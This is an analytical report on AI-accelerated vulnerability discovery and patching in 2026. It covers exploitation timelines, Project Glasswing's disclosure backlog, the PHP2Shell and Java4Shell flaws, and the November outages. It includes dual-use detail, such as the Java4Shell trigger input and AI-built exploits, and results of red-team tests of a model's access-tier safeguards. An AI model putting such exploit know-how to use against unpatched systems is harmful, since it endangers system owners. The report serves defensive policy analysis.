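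VulnCheck's is the most useful of the three for judging change, because it uses a median and compares 2026 with 2025. The drop may mean that attackers are working faster. But the increase in new flaws may also have given them more recent ones to use, which would lower the typical age of an exploited flaw even if they worked no faster. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to study patches and turn n-days into attacks quickly.

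### Do only a few flaws matter?

Many security specialists reply that this need not overwhelm defenders. Attackers use a small fraction of flaws, so an owner who repairs those quickly can leave the others for later. In June, FIRST found that the patching load stays flat if owners count only flaws that attackers are using or are likely to use soon. CISA took a similar view that month, dropping its fixed patch deadlines and telling organisations to start with exploited flaws and machines reachable from the internet.

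Severity ratings are a poor guide to which flaws to patch first if used alone, though they do help predict which ones attackers will use. Zero Day Clock found that attackers used about 270 of every 10,000 critical flaws within 90 days of publication, compared with 92 of every 10,000 rated high. But a firm that rushed to patch only critical flaws would miss 61% of the flaws that attackers used, because far more flaws are rated below critical.

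A worked example shows how much a better ranking could achieve. Suppose developers disclose 700 flaws in a firm's software in a year and attackers exploit ten of them, close to VulnCheck's 1.4%. The first attacks come on the ten days used earlier, from day −120 to day 30. The firm can rush 14 patches, or 2% of the total, and install them on day 3, but it installs the rest on day 43. The last column adds up the days on which attackers were using a flaw that had a patch the firm had not yet installed.

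| How the firm chooses | Exploited flaws still open at the first attack | Days of exposure after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| No priorities: everything on day 43 | 10 of 10 | 345 |
| Rushes a patch once it learns of attacks | 10 of 10 | 65 |
| Predicts all ten and patches them on day 3 | 5 of 10 | 12 |
| Same prediction, but a tenth of machines wait until day 43 | 10 of 10 on those machines | 345 on those machines, 12 on the rest |

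In the second row, the firm hears about an attack five days after it starts and needs three more days to patch. The three zero-days are already public when their patches come out, so the firm needs only the three days to patch them. Rushing in this way cuts exposure by about 80% without AI, and it takes at most 14 urgent patches instead of 700.

It doesn't close the gap for any flaw, however, because a list of known exploited flaws includes only those that attackers have already used. To get ahead of attackers, the firm has to guess which flaws they will use next. Perfect guesses close the gap on five flaws and nearly eliminate exposure on the other five. But if the ranking overlooks the flaw that attackers first use on day 4, that flaw stays open for 39 days, more than three times the combined exposure from all the others.

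Attackers used the three zero-days for a total of 155 days before patches existed, and no ranking can shorten that time either. The firm could shorten it only by other means, such as disconnecting the affected machines. The example is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the first attack on anyone as an attack on this firm.

Abbasi reports that owners repaired 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025 before CISA listed those flaws, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share repaired early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Equal access to AI might help defenders directly here, because an owner could give each new patch to the same model that attackers use and prioritise the patches that the model easily turns into attacks.

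The last row of the table is the most serious problem for the argument, and real firms' patching looks similar. CISA's list contains only flaws that attackers have used, so firms that prioritise well fix these first. Even so, organisations fully fixed about a quarter of them, and a third of instances were still open after four weeks. CISO Platform, a blog for heads of security, says that even strong programmes leave 60 to 70% of instances open after seven days. India's cybersecurity agency has asked organisations to fix such flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. Verizon's median time for a full fix is 43 days, 86 times as long.

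The reply is right that most of the 100,000 flaws can wait, and an owner who treats them all alike wastes effort. Good ranking would also keep owners from being overwhelmed as disclosures rise. But ranking doesn't help when an owner can't restart a machine to install a patch, and that problem already delays patches for the most dangerous flaws.

### What AI changed and what was already under way

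Several trends that people now blame on AI began before the models they have in mind. Time-to-exploit had fallen from 63 days to below zero by 2024. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the US National Vulnerability Database received 263% more submissions in 2025 than in 2020. The number of instances in Abbasi's records grew nearly eightfold in four years, and full patching slowed before the surge in AI discovery of flaws.

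The clearest effect of AI is on discovery by defenders. The jump in serious flaws reported by large, careful organisations came within months of the release of the new models, and some developers credit their own AI tools. The mix of flaws may have changed too. Google found that half of the flaws it identified as probably AI-discovered would let an attacker remotely run commands on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers attribute much of this difference to research programmes aiming the tools at critical systems.

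These discoveries can still harm owners. An AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of disclosure. Google describes the exploitation of flaws found by AI as an early indicator, not a trend.

Attackers have used AI to automate the study of patches in at least one operation, and AI is a plausible cause of the rise in n-days. Nobody has separated its effect from those of more disclosures, busier criminals or closer monitoring. The number of zero-days has been stable except in August, which suggests that AI has so far helped attackers use published flaws more than it has helped them find secret ones.

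The test proposed earlier was whether patch latency falls at least as fast as time-to-exploit when both sides have similar models. VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell by a third between 2025 and the first half of 2026. To keep pace, the time owners take to patch fully would have to fall from 43 days to about 29. There is no comparable figure for owners yet, because Verizon's latest data end in October 2025.

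## What happened when defenders got a powerful model first

Project Glasswing provides the fullest public record of what defenders did once AI models became very good at finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model and withheld it from the public, which favoured defenders more than equal access would. If defenders still struggled to fix the flaws it found, they would probably have done no better had attackers received the model on the same day.

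### The terms of the head start

The programme began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

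Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In June it expanded the programme to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

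Glasswing is an imperfect experiment because attackers had other AI models throughout, and nobody can observe what would have happened if everyone had received Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic also did much of the searching of open-source software itself and sent the results to the maintainers. With equal access, the maintainers could have run the model themselves and chosen when.

Outsiders can follow only this open-source part of the programme. Anthropic's public records don't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*).

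### From 37,966 candidates to 629 known fixes

Open-source projects depend on *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes go into the code, many of them volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard showing how many flaws its models have found in such projects and how far each has progressed towards a fix.

A *candidate* is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model reports. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is, and reports it to the maintainer if the flaw is real. The maintainer then has to understand the report, write or check a fix, and release it. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this review, some of whom ask for unreviewed findings.

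By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94%). Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and responded to 3,635. Anthropic knew of released fixes for 629, or 12% of the reports.

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without outside review and only 1,862 came through the firms, so 4,147 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws don't appear among the reports. Anthropic attributes many unreported flaws to a lack of capacity. It also counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the dashboard doesn't show how many of the 4,147 are real dangers that maintainers haven't heard about.

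Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, recorded the totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which makes a comparison possible.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Known fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

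The share doubled, but maintainers had only recently received many of the reports counted in November's 12%. A fairer measure would be the share fixed among the 1,596 flaws reported by May. The dashboard doesn't show how many of those flaws maintainers have fixed, but with only 629 fixes in total, at most 39% had a known fix more than five months later. The real share is lower if any of the 629 fixes were for flaws reported after May.

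That limit could be higher if some of the reports are duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company stopped counting many reports in November because they described the same flaw as another report. Most of these were probably unreviewed, since the number of unreviewed reports fell from nearly 5,000 in early October to 3,225. If a third of the May group's 1,129 unreviewed reports were duplicates too, the group would shrink to about 1,220 flaws and the limit would rise to 52%.

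Between the two dates, the models produced about 640 candidates a week, while the number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of known fixes by about 23. Removing duplicates lowered the report count, but the backlog would have grown anyway, as Faghani's model predicts when discovery is faster than repair.

Maintainers gave priority to dangerous flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update with the same title as the launch announcement, estimates that maintainers had received 530 reports of high or critical severity and had patched 75, or 14%. On those figures, they had patched 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Leaving a minor flaw open for a while can be sensible, so the low overall share of flaws patched partly reflects good judgement, but most of the serious flaws were also still open in May.

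Deciding which flaws are serious takes work too. The firms had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% deserved that rating. A maintainer who trusted the model's ratings would rush to fix many flaws that could wait.

### Organisations that repair their own code

Organisations that control their own code reported much faster progress. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. These fixes help explain the April jump in Mozilla's security fixes.

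Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that companies use to scan their own code and draft repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. At the time, open-source maintainers were known to have made 97 fixes from Mythos Preview's reports. Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model that was weaker at this work than Mythos Preview.

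The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how many companies used the tool, how serious the flaws were, or how many the companies found but didn't fix. A large group of companies might fix 2,100 easy flaws and still have a large backlog.

Ownership explains much of the difference anyway. When a company's own staff find a flaw, they usually have the code, the tests and permission to change the program. Managers can move paid developers from other work for a week. Staff also avoid the steps that an outsider who finds an open-source flaw must complete before repair starts: writing a report for a stranger, proving to a sceptical volunteer that the flaw is real, and agreeing on a date for making it public.

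Who maintains the code matters more than whether it is open-source. Firefox is open-source, but Mozilla employs developers to maintain it. A small project that billions of devices use may depend on a few people working in their spare time.

The programme's October results cover many more partners but include less detail about repair. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scanning found another 5,500 between April and October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches so far and notes that only 33 organisations supplied the data.

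Dividing 9,300 by the total gives about 7%, but that figure means little because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. If the partners that disclosed had found half of all the flaws, they would have patched about 14% of the flaws they found. If they had found only a tenth, they would have patched about 72%. The survey therefore can't show whether partners are keeping up.

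Anthropic expects the true number of discoveries to be at least five times higher because so few partners answered, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That estimate assumes the other partners resemble the 33 that answered, but organisations with impressive results may be more willing to reply. A higher number of discoveries also wouldn't show how many of the flaws were repaired.

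EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for its own systems beside the 629 open-source fixes. An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. It still fits the pattern that organisations can act quickly on systems they control.

### What maintainers are short of

In May, Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. It also reported that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But that average, like Verizon's 43 days, can include only patched flaws, and the great majority were still open in May.

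A maintainer who receives ten reports has to reproduce each crash and decide whether it matters before fixing anything. If each report takes three hours and the maintainer has six spare hours a week, checking all ten takes five weeks, while a better model can produce the next ten in a day.

Reviewing reports before sending them spares maintainers the work of sorting through them, but the reviewers become the bottleneck. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the company's response, a free service called OSS Scanner. Maintainers ask for a scan of their code and sort through the results themselves.

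Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had looked at 34 of them. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, but hadn't yet decided on the other nine. So about three-quarters of the reports he had settled were false alarms, compared with 6% of those the security firms reviewed.

These rates are compatible, because the firms examined different findings and counted a flaw as real even if it was unimportant or already known. cURL has also attracted an unusual number of AI-written reports, so its easier flaws may already have been found. But Stenberg's experience shows that a service can save Anthropic's reviewers time by shifting the reviewing to volunteers.

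Supporters of the programme expected AI to lighten this load. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that finding and repairing flaws faster could dramatically reduce the security burden on maintainers. Zemlin (2026) quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who had been sceptical but now called some AI-written patches "pretty good". A good draft saves time, but somebody must still check it, and checking took far longer than drafting in the study of AI-written patches for DARPA's planted flaws.

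Most of the support for maintainers has also come as access to AI. The $4 million that Anthropic donated at launch went to organisations such as the Apache Software Foundation, which decide how to spend it. An equal split among the 680 projects that had received reports by November would give each about $5,900, enough to pay a skilled developer only briefly. A later fund of $35 million consists of usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Maintainers can use credits to draft and test patches as well as to search for flaws, but credits don't provide the judgement of someone who knows the project.

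Anthropic has taken some steps that address this shortage. It has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers process security reports. It also agrees with a project's maintainers on a workable rate for reports before sending a large batch.

### Doubts about the figures

Several critics doubt that Anthropic's numbers can be taken at face value. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. He also rejected the common view that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models.

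Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about trust by publishing a ledger with a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash to see whether the finding was altered. But a hash doesn't show that a flaw was serious or that the model found it more easily than a rival would have.

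In May, Anthropic gave two reasons why the patch count might make progress look worse than it was. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for the fix with its own model and may miss it. Most maintainers also still had time left in the 90 days Anthropic allows before it publishes a flaw.

Anthropic's count misses some fixes, but it would have to be missing three of every four for maintainers to have patched half of the 5,087 reported flaws. The 90-day window no longer explains much of the low number of known fixes either. It had closed by 20 August for every flaw reported by 22 May, but more than two months later at most 39% of those flaws, or perhaps 52% excluding duplicates, had a known fix.

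The most detailed outside count comes from VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, compared with 37,966 findings.

That comparison is too harsh on maintainers, who never received most of the 37,966. The 217 is also lower than Anthropic's own count of 629 fixes because Garrity counts only ledger entries marked as fixed. Poireault's breakdown of the same ledger has another 4,866 entries that maintainers have received but that are not marked as fixed. Adding the 217 gives nearly the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports, so about 400 of the 629 fixes must be among the unmarked entries. The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details.

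Garrity also treats the 1,654 duplicates as evidence that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the figure mostly reflects its models reporting the same flaw repeatedly. Garrity's earlier *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* has better evidence of rediscovery. It identifies several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, and an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

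Garrity separately counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. At VulnCheck's usual exploitation rate of 1.4%, he would have expected about six. He concludes that the evidence doesn't support the warnings about danger.

Low exploitation could also mean that the head start worked. Developers often publish a CVE when they release a fix, so attackers may have had little time to use these flaws. The count leaves out flaws that are still secret and unpatched. CVE credits also follow no standard and are often incomplete, as VulnCheck notes. Garrity's count is good evidence that Glasswing has not caused a wave of attacks, but it only weakly supports the claim that attackers with the same model would have done little harm.

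### Shorter deadlines for maintainers

Anthropic now expects other people's models to find the same flaws soon. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will publish high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and other flaws after 45 days. For flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, it will agree on a timeline with the developer.

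Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. It will cut the deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

Publishing flaws after 30 days instead of 90 helps only if the shorter deadline persuades maintainers to fix many more flaws in time, or if owners can use the published details to protect themselves without a patch. The argument for a shorter deadline is that secrecy protects nobody if attackers can find the flaw themselves. But suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers find 10% of the flaws they don't yet know about each month. Of 100 flaws that stay unpatched, they would know about 10 after 30 days and about 27 after 90. Publishing at 30 days would reveal the other 90 to them.

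The record so far gives little reason to expect deadlines to speed up fixes from volunteer maintainers. Anthropic is still holding reports of serious vulnerabilities that have passed the current 90-day limit, and it has given those maintainers another 30 days. A deadline can make an inattentive company act, but it doesn't give a volunteer with a full queue more time. Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure and plans to include a patch or a temporary protective measure with each report where possible.

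### Who should get access, and what else they need

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon coined the term *differential access* in 2025 for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. In its simplest form, which Glasswing uses, defenders get a model earlier or with fewer restrictions than others. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that this gives defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities and distribute patches before the same ability spreads.

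The open-source figures support that argument. By 22 May, maintainers had released known fixes for 6% of the reported flaws. Had Anthropic given the model to everyone in April, attackers could have searched the same code and probably found many of the other 94%, since separate runs of one model tend to find the same flaws. But if Schneier is right that other models are as good, attackers could already have found those flaws, and the restriction gave defenders less extra time than Anthropic believed.

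OpenAI chose a broader programme that gives vetted defenders different levels of access to models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. The company calls this approach "controlled acceleration". By May its Daybreak programme offered GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work, according to The Hacker News (2026). A larger group includes more of the people who maintain important systems, but it is harder to supervise and gives criminals more chances to pose as defenders.

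Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's design. In October it merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals and created three levels of access. The broadest, Defense Access, allows work such as studying malicious software and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks, and Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and flight controls.

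Anthropic tested these limits with ten simulated cyber operations, each attempted five times. A user without special access could not get past the first request in any of the 50 trials. Defense Access blocked 46 trials, and the model succeeded in the other four. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34. A company can therefore control quite precisely what a model will do for different customers, at least in its own tests. But that control doesn't help a customer who lacks the staff to act on the model's results.

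Ee and Kraprayoon make this objection to both companies. They compare restricted access to a Covid-19 lockdown, which saves lives only if people use the time to make and distribute vaccines. They argue that neither company had a concrete plan for using that access to protect hospitals, utilities and ports. They propose that governments decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools suited to those defenders' equipment, and send engineers to install them. One existing example, the US programme UPGRADE, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment.

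The difference between Mozilla and small open-source projects supports their objection, but access did produce results where an organisation already had paid developers and control of its code. The model's effect depended on the capacity a project already had to fix bugs, so similar reports could lead to hundreds of fixes in one project and an unanswered email in another.

Since October, hospitals of any size can apply for Defense Access. A hospital could use it to investigate a break-in or check whether a known flaw affects its systems. If the model found a new flaw in a scanner's software, the hospital would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. Even well-funded defenders can have trouble using what they obtain. Infosecurity Magazine's *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* reports that, in a survey commissioned by the security company Chainguard,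 39% of security leaders had bought tools that they had not yet rolled out.

Restricting a model also has drawbacks. It delays useful products, makes the company's claims harder to check, and favours the organisations the company selects, which in Glasswing's first months were mostly large American firms. The restriction also can't last. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models trail the best ones by about eight months. If that holds for cyber abilities, anyone could run a model comparable to Mythos Preview from about December 2026. On 2 November, about five weeks before then, 4,458 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers still had no known fix.

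## Emergency patching in 2026: exploits before the fix and outages after it

Most of the projects in Anthropic's backlog are little known outside the software industry. In October and November 2026, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP and Java, two programming languages that much of the world's software depends on, and system owners everywhere had to patch in a hurry. After failures at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and Apple in mid-November, many people asked whether hurried patching was breaking systems.

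### The PHP flaws of October

PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. The two PHP2Shell flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, had a sign of one of them in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). A developer working through the results of a security audit noticed that PHP could mishandle its memory after running out of it. Nobody knew how to turn this into an attack, the possible fixes might have broken existing programs, and the security team couldn't agree on one, so the work stalled.

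On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a way to attack the same weakness. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz found another route on 24 August. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher told WIRED that nobody had fixed the bug because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Human skill still mattered, since a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that a person at Calif decided where the AI should look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004. But three teams reached one old weakness within two weeks, so attackers with similar tools might have reached it too.

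The PHP project released its patches 71 days after Calif's report. During that time, AI helped check reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged the reports and chose the repair. The developers, security companies and distributors had agreed to keep the flaws secret until 22 October, when everyone could patch at once, but this *embargo* failed two days early.

The timeline combines the PHP Foundation's account, summarised in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with statements by Amazon and the network company Cloudflare.

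| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the coming patches and moves them forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working |
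| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest demonstration exploit that Amazon found appears |
| 21 October, about 05:00 | Cloudflare starts blocking known forms of the attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes packages containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patches |

The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard because attackers could study its packages before most owners had a fix. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release, saying he had consulted other researchers and released the fix to everyone, not only to customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The release may have helped attackers, but it can't have started the rush, because a demonstration exploit existed more than five hours earlier. Calif's video is a more likely trigger.

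For about 12 hours, exploits existed but most owners had no patch. They could use a *compensating control*, a measure that blocks or limits an attack without removing the vulnerability. Cloudflare's blocking rules covered even its free customers. Other owners disconnected their machines, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised them to consider if they couldn't patch right away. The UK government took 32 services offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website where it published its guidance.

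### When did exploitation begin?

Amazon has real but limited evidence of an attack before the patch. On Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses describes one exploitation attempt on 17 October from an internet address belonging to a commercial anonymising service. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes a fuller text in which Amazon says it is unclear how the attacker learned of the flaws. The attacker may have got the details from someone inside the embargo or found the flaws independently.

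The PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters there was no reported exploitation before the fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). That is compatible with Amazon's report if she meant successful attacks, because a decoy has nothing to steal. Cloudflare also saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by that night. These attempts did not necessarily succeed, and some may have come from researchers checking for the flaw.

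The first dated campaign against real systems came later. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that from 30 October attackers used the flaws against Check Point security gateways and installed backdoors and destructive tools. Others targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat was overblown because the attack is difficult on a live system.

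Time-to-exploit for PHP is therefore −4 days if a catalogue includes attempts like the one on Amazon's decoy, and +9 days if it includes only attacks with victims, which here means the Check Point campaign.

The PHP project warned owners on 20 October, about ten days before the first known campaign. Owners who patched within a week did so before the attacks began, unless earlier break-ins come to light. Those who still had not patched on 19 November, 30 days after the warning, had a gap of at least 20 days between the first campaign and the fix.

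Many owners seem to be in that position. Cybernews' *PHP security Groundhog Day* (2026) cites a count by the scanning company Censys of more than 50 million exposed servers, over half of them still unpatched on 19 November. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* reports estimates of only about two million to more than five million exposed hosts, so Censys is probably counting something much broader. Scans are also unreliable here. Some servers hide their PHP version, and Linux suppliers often repair an old version without changing its number, so a repaired server can look vulnerable. An executive at the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that external scans misled teams in both directions.

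Installing one update was not enough, either. On 23 October the PHP project announced a related flaw that affected servers with the new patches, but only in an unusual configuration, and told owners to switch off a feature until the next release. That release came out on 19 November and fixed 18 flaws, seven of them critical.

### The Java flaw of November

Calif also found the Java flaw, called Java4Shell. One of its researchers, Quang Luong, pointed OpenAI's coding agent Codex at complex parts of OpenJDK, the open-source code that most versions of Java are based on. Most of the early findings were useless. According to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), Calif says that finding the flaw took about an hour, that building a working exploit took two more, and that the AI cost less than $200.

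The flaw is in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as text. A message of 64 letter As and an equals sign makes Java write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Calif exploited this to take over several widely used business programs in their default configurations without logging in.

Some details of this flaw also leaked before the planned date. Oracle released its fix on 17 November at 21:00 UTC, and Calif published its analysis the same day. This time the researchers withheld the exploits for particular programs and released only code that checks whether a machine has the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports that nobody had seen attacks by 18 November.

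The flaw is also harder to use than the publicity suggested. It affects only computers whose processors have a particular set of fast instructions, and an attacker needs a different method for each program. Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers found it trivial to crash an affected server, but taking it over requires a second leak of information from its memory. The researchers don't expect widespread exploitation. Calif's chief executive thinks the difficulty gives administrators some time, but expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for five to ten years.

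His estimate is plausible because copies of Java are hard to find. Many business programs contain their own copy, so updating the operating system's copy leaves those programs vulnerable, as Mynavi News' *Oracle Javaに11件の脆弱性、「Java4Shell」は認証不要でコード実行の恐れ* (2026) explains. Each Java supplier also releases its fixed version on its own schedule. Two days after the fix, there was no public count of how many owners had installed it.

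Owners who couldn't update could turn off the fast instructions with a setting, but this might slow Java down and would not protect against the ten other Java flaws that Oracle fixed that day. One version of the setting stops Java from starting on ARM processors, which don't have the flaw, so an administrator who hurriedly applied that version everywhere would have caused an outage on any ARM machines.

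### The outages of 12 to 17 November

Each organisation has given a cause for its failure, though some of the accounts are preliminary.

| Organisation | Date | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | A defect introduced in July in the servers that route its network traffic, exposed by a surge in load |
| FAA | 13 November | Excessive data traffic that overwhelmed old telecoms equipment |
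| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug in a hardware system on its own premises |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |

Microsoft's email and chat services failed for about a day. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, described in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), about 14% of server capacity was already unavailable when a routine switchover added traffic. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded them, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft says neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent was responsible.

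The FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt. A contractor had been installing a new router at a site in Arkansas, one of two that investigators linked to the excess traffic. The FAA's administrator said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" but had not yet established the root cause.

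None of these accounts names a security patch. Apple's "internal update" may have been one, and so may the July change at Microsoft, but neither company's explanation confirms it or rules it out. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* also reports failures at Workday, United Airlines and a classified network of the US National Security Agency, but gives no confirmed cause for any of them.

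The idea that rushed patches caused the outages comes from outside these organisations. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, argues that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that this is "itself a source of failure". Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said that companies' patches at times cause short-term disruption. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports both remarks, along with testimony from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, that there was no indication that the outages were related. These views are compatible, because separate companies could each have broken their own systems by patching too fast, without any technical link between the failures.

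The experts' case depends mainly on the amount of patching. Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. They also report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the flood has peaked, while a senior security official at Anthropic predicts a larger wave within months.

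The volume of patches makes a patch-related failure more likely, but it doesn't show that a patch caused any of these four. Large organisations also have failures for ordinary reasons. The FAA's previous nationwide halt was in January 2023, long before the surge in patches. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 had nothing to do with AI either, and it led one Boston hospital to cancel all non-urgent surgery, according to WSGW's *What to know as Microsoft clients hit by massive global outages*.

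News reports can't show how often emergency patches cause outages, because a bank that installs 500 fixes without trouble doesn't make the news. They also can't show how many break-ins those fixes prevented. Evidence on attacks is incomplete too, and Japan's computer emergency centre warned that finding no trace of an intruder doesn't prove a PHP server is clean. Banks and regulators could better estimate the outage rate by recording every emergency patch, how long the owner tested it, and whether anyone had to undo it.

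### Testing longer or staying exposed

Installing a patch immediately risks breaking a working system, but testing it first leaves the system open to attack in the meantime. The best choice depends on how likely an attack is during the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outage would cost a hospital $1 million and a break-in $20 million. An untested patch has a 4% chance of causing an outage, and each day of testing halves that chance. While the patch waits, the daily chance of a break-in is 0.01% for an ordinary flaw and 0.2% for an emergency like the PHP flaw. The table gives the combined expected cost of outages and break-ins.

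| Situation | Install at once | Test 1 day | Test 2 days | Test 3 days | Test 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | $40,000 | $22,000 | $14,000 | $11,000 | $10,500 |
| Emergency | $40,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $125,000 | $162,500 |
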